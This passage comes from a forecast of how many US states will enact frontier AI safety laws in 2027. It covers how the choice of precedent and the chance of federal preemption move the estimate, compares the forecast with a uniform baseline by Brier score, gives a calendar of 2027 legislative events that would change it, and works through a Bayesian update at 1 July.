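The choice of precedent changes the forecast by up to eight laws, while raising the chance of preemption from zero to 25% changes it by less than half a law. Time spent on the reference class therefore improves the 2027 forecast more than time spent following Congress. That would change in a forecast for 2030, because a preemptive law would then have several sessions to stop states from acting.

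### Markets and other forecasts

No prediction market or forecasting platform appears to have an open question on how many new frontier laws states will adopt in 2027. If one opens, its prices can be compared with those implied by the table of ranges, such as 53 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if at least three more states adopt a law.

Share prices are a poor guide to state safety laws. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which Smith treats as a response to the new political landscape, but investors were also weighing federal regulation and the supply of computing power from data centres.

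In June, Levy reported an expectation that frontier laws would spread beyond Illinois, without specifying to how many states. One new adopter would arguably make that expectation correct, and the forecast probability of at least one is 91%.

At the end of 2027, anyone can compare the state-by-state chances with a simpler forecast that gives each of the 47 states the same 7.4%. If the chances in the table are right, their expected Brier score is 0.063, compared with 0.069 for the simpler forecast. This improvement is only 9%, so the simpler forecast could easily score better in a single year by luck.

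### What should change the forecast in 2027

| Date | Event | Change to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect | Up if the first reports reveal a serious incident |
| January | Most legislatures open, including Nebraska's on the 6th and Texas's on the 12th | Up for states where a committee chair or majority leader files a frontier bill |
| January onwards | The new Congress takes up AI bills | Down if a bill that limits state laws passes either chamber, little change if it lets stricter state laws stand |
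| By mid-March | Many filing deadlines pass, including Texas's on the 12th | Down for states with no frontier bill |
| 31 May | Texas's 140-day session ends | Close to zero for Texas unless a bill is awaiting signature |
| 1 July | Most sessions are over | Down sharply if no legislature has passed a frontier bill |
| Autumn | California decides on AB 1 | No change to the count, but stricter terms become more likely in later laws if it passes |

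The opening date for Nebraska comes from Nebraska Legislature's *Tentative 2027 Legislative Session*.

The 1 July check can use the model. In 2025, states had enacted 76% of the year's AI laws by that date. If frontier laws follow similar timing in 2027, the chance that none has passed by 1 July is 25% in a quiet year, 6% in an ordinary year and almost zero in a burst. If none has passed, multiplying these chances by the starting weights of 45%, 40% and 15% and rescaling the results to total 100% raises the chance of a quiet year to 83%. The expected number of new laws for the whole year then drops from 3.4 to about 0.5.

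The check should count bills that legislatures have passed, whether or not governors have signed them. Governors signed all three existing frontier laws after 1 July, but the legislatures of New York and Illinois had passed theirs before that date. A forecaster who counted only signed bills could wrongly conclude that no law would be enacted that year while several bills were awaiting signature.
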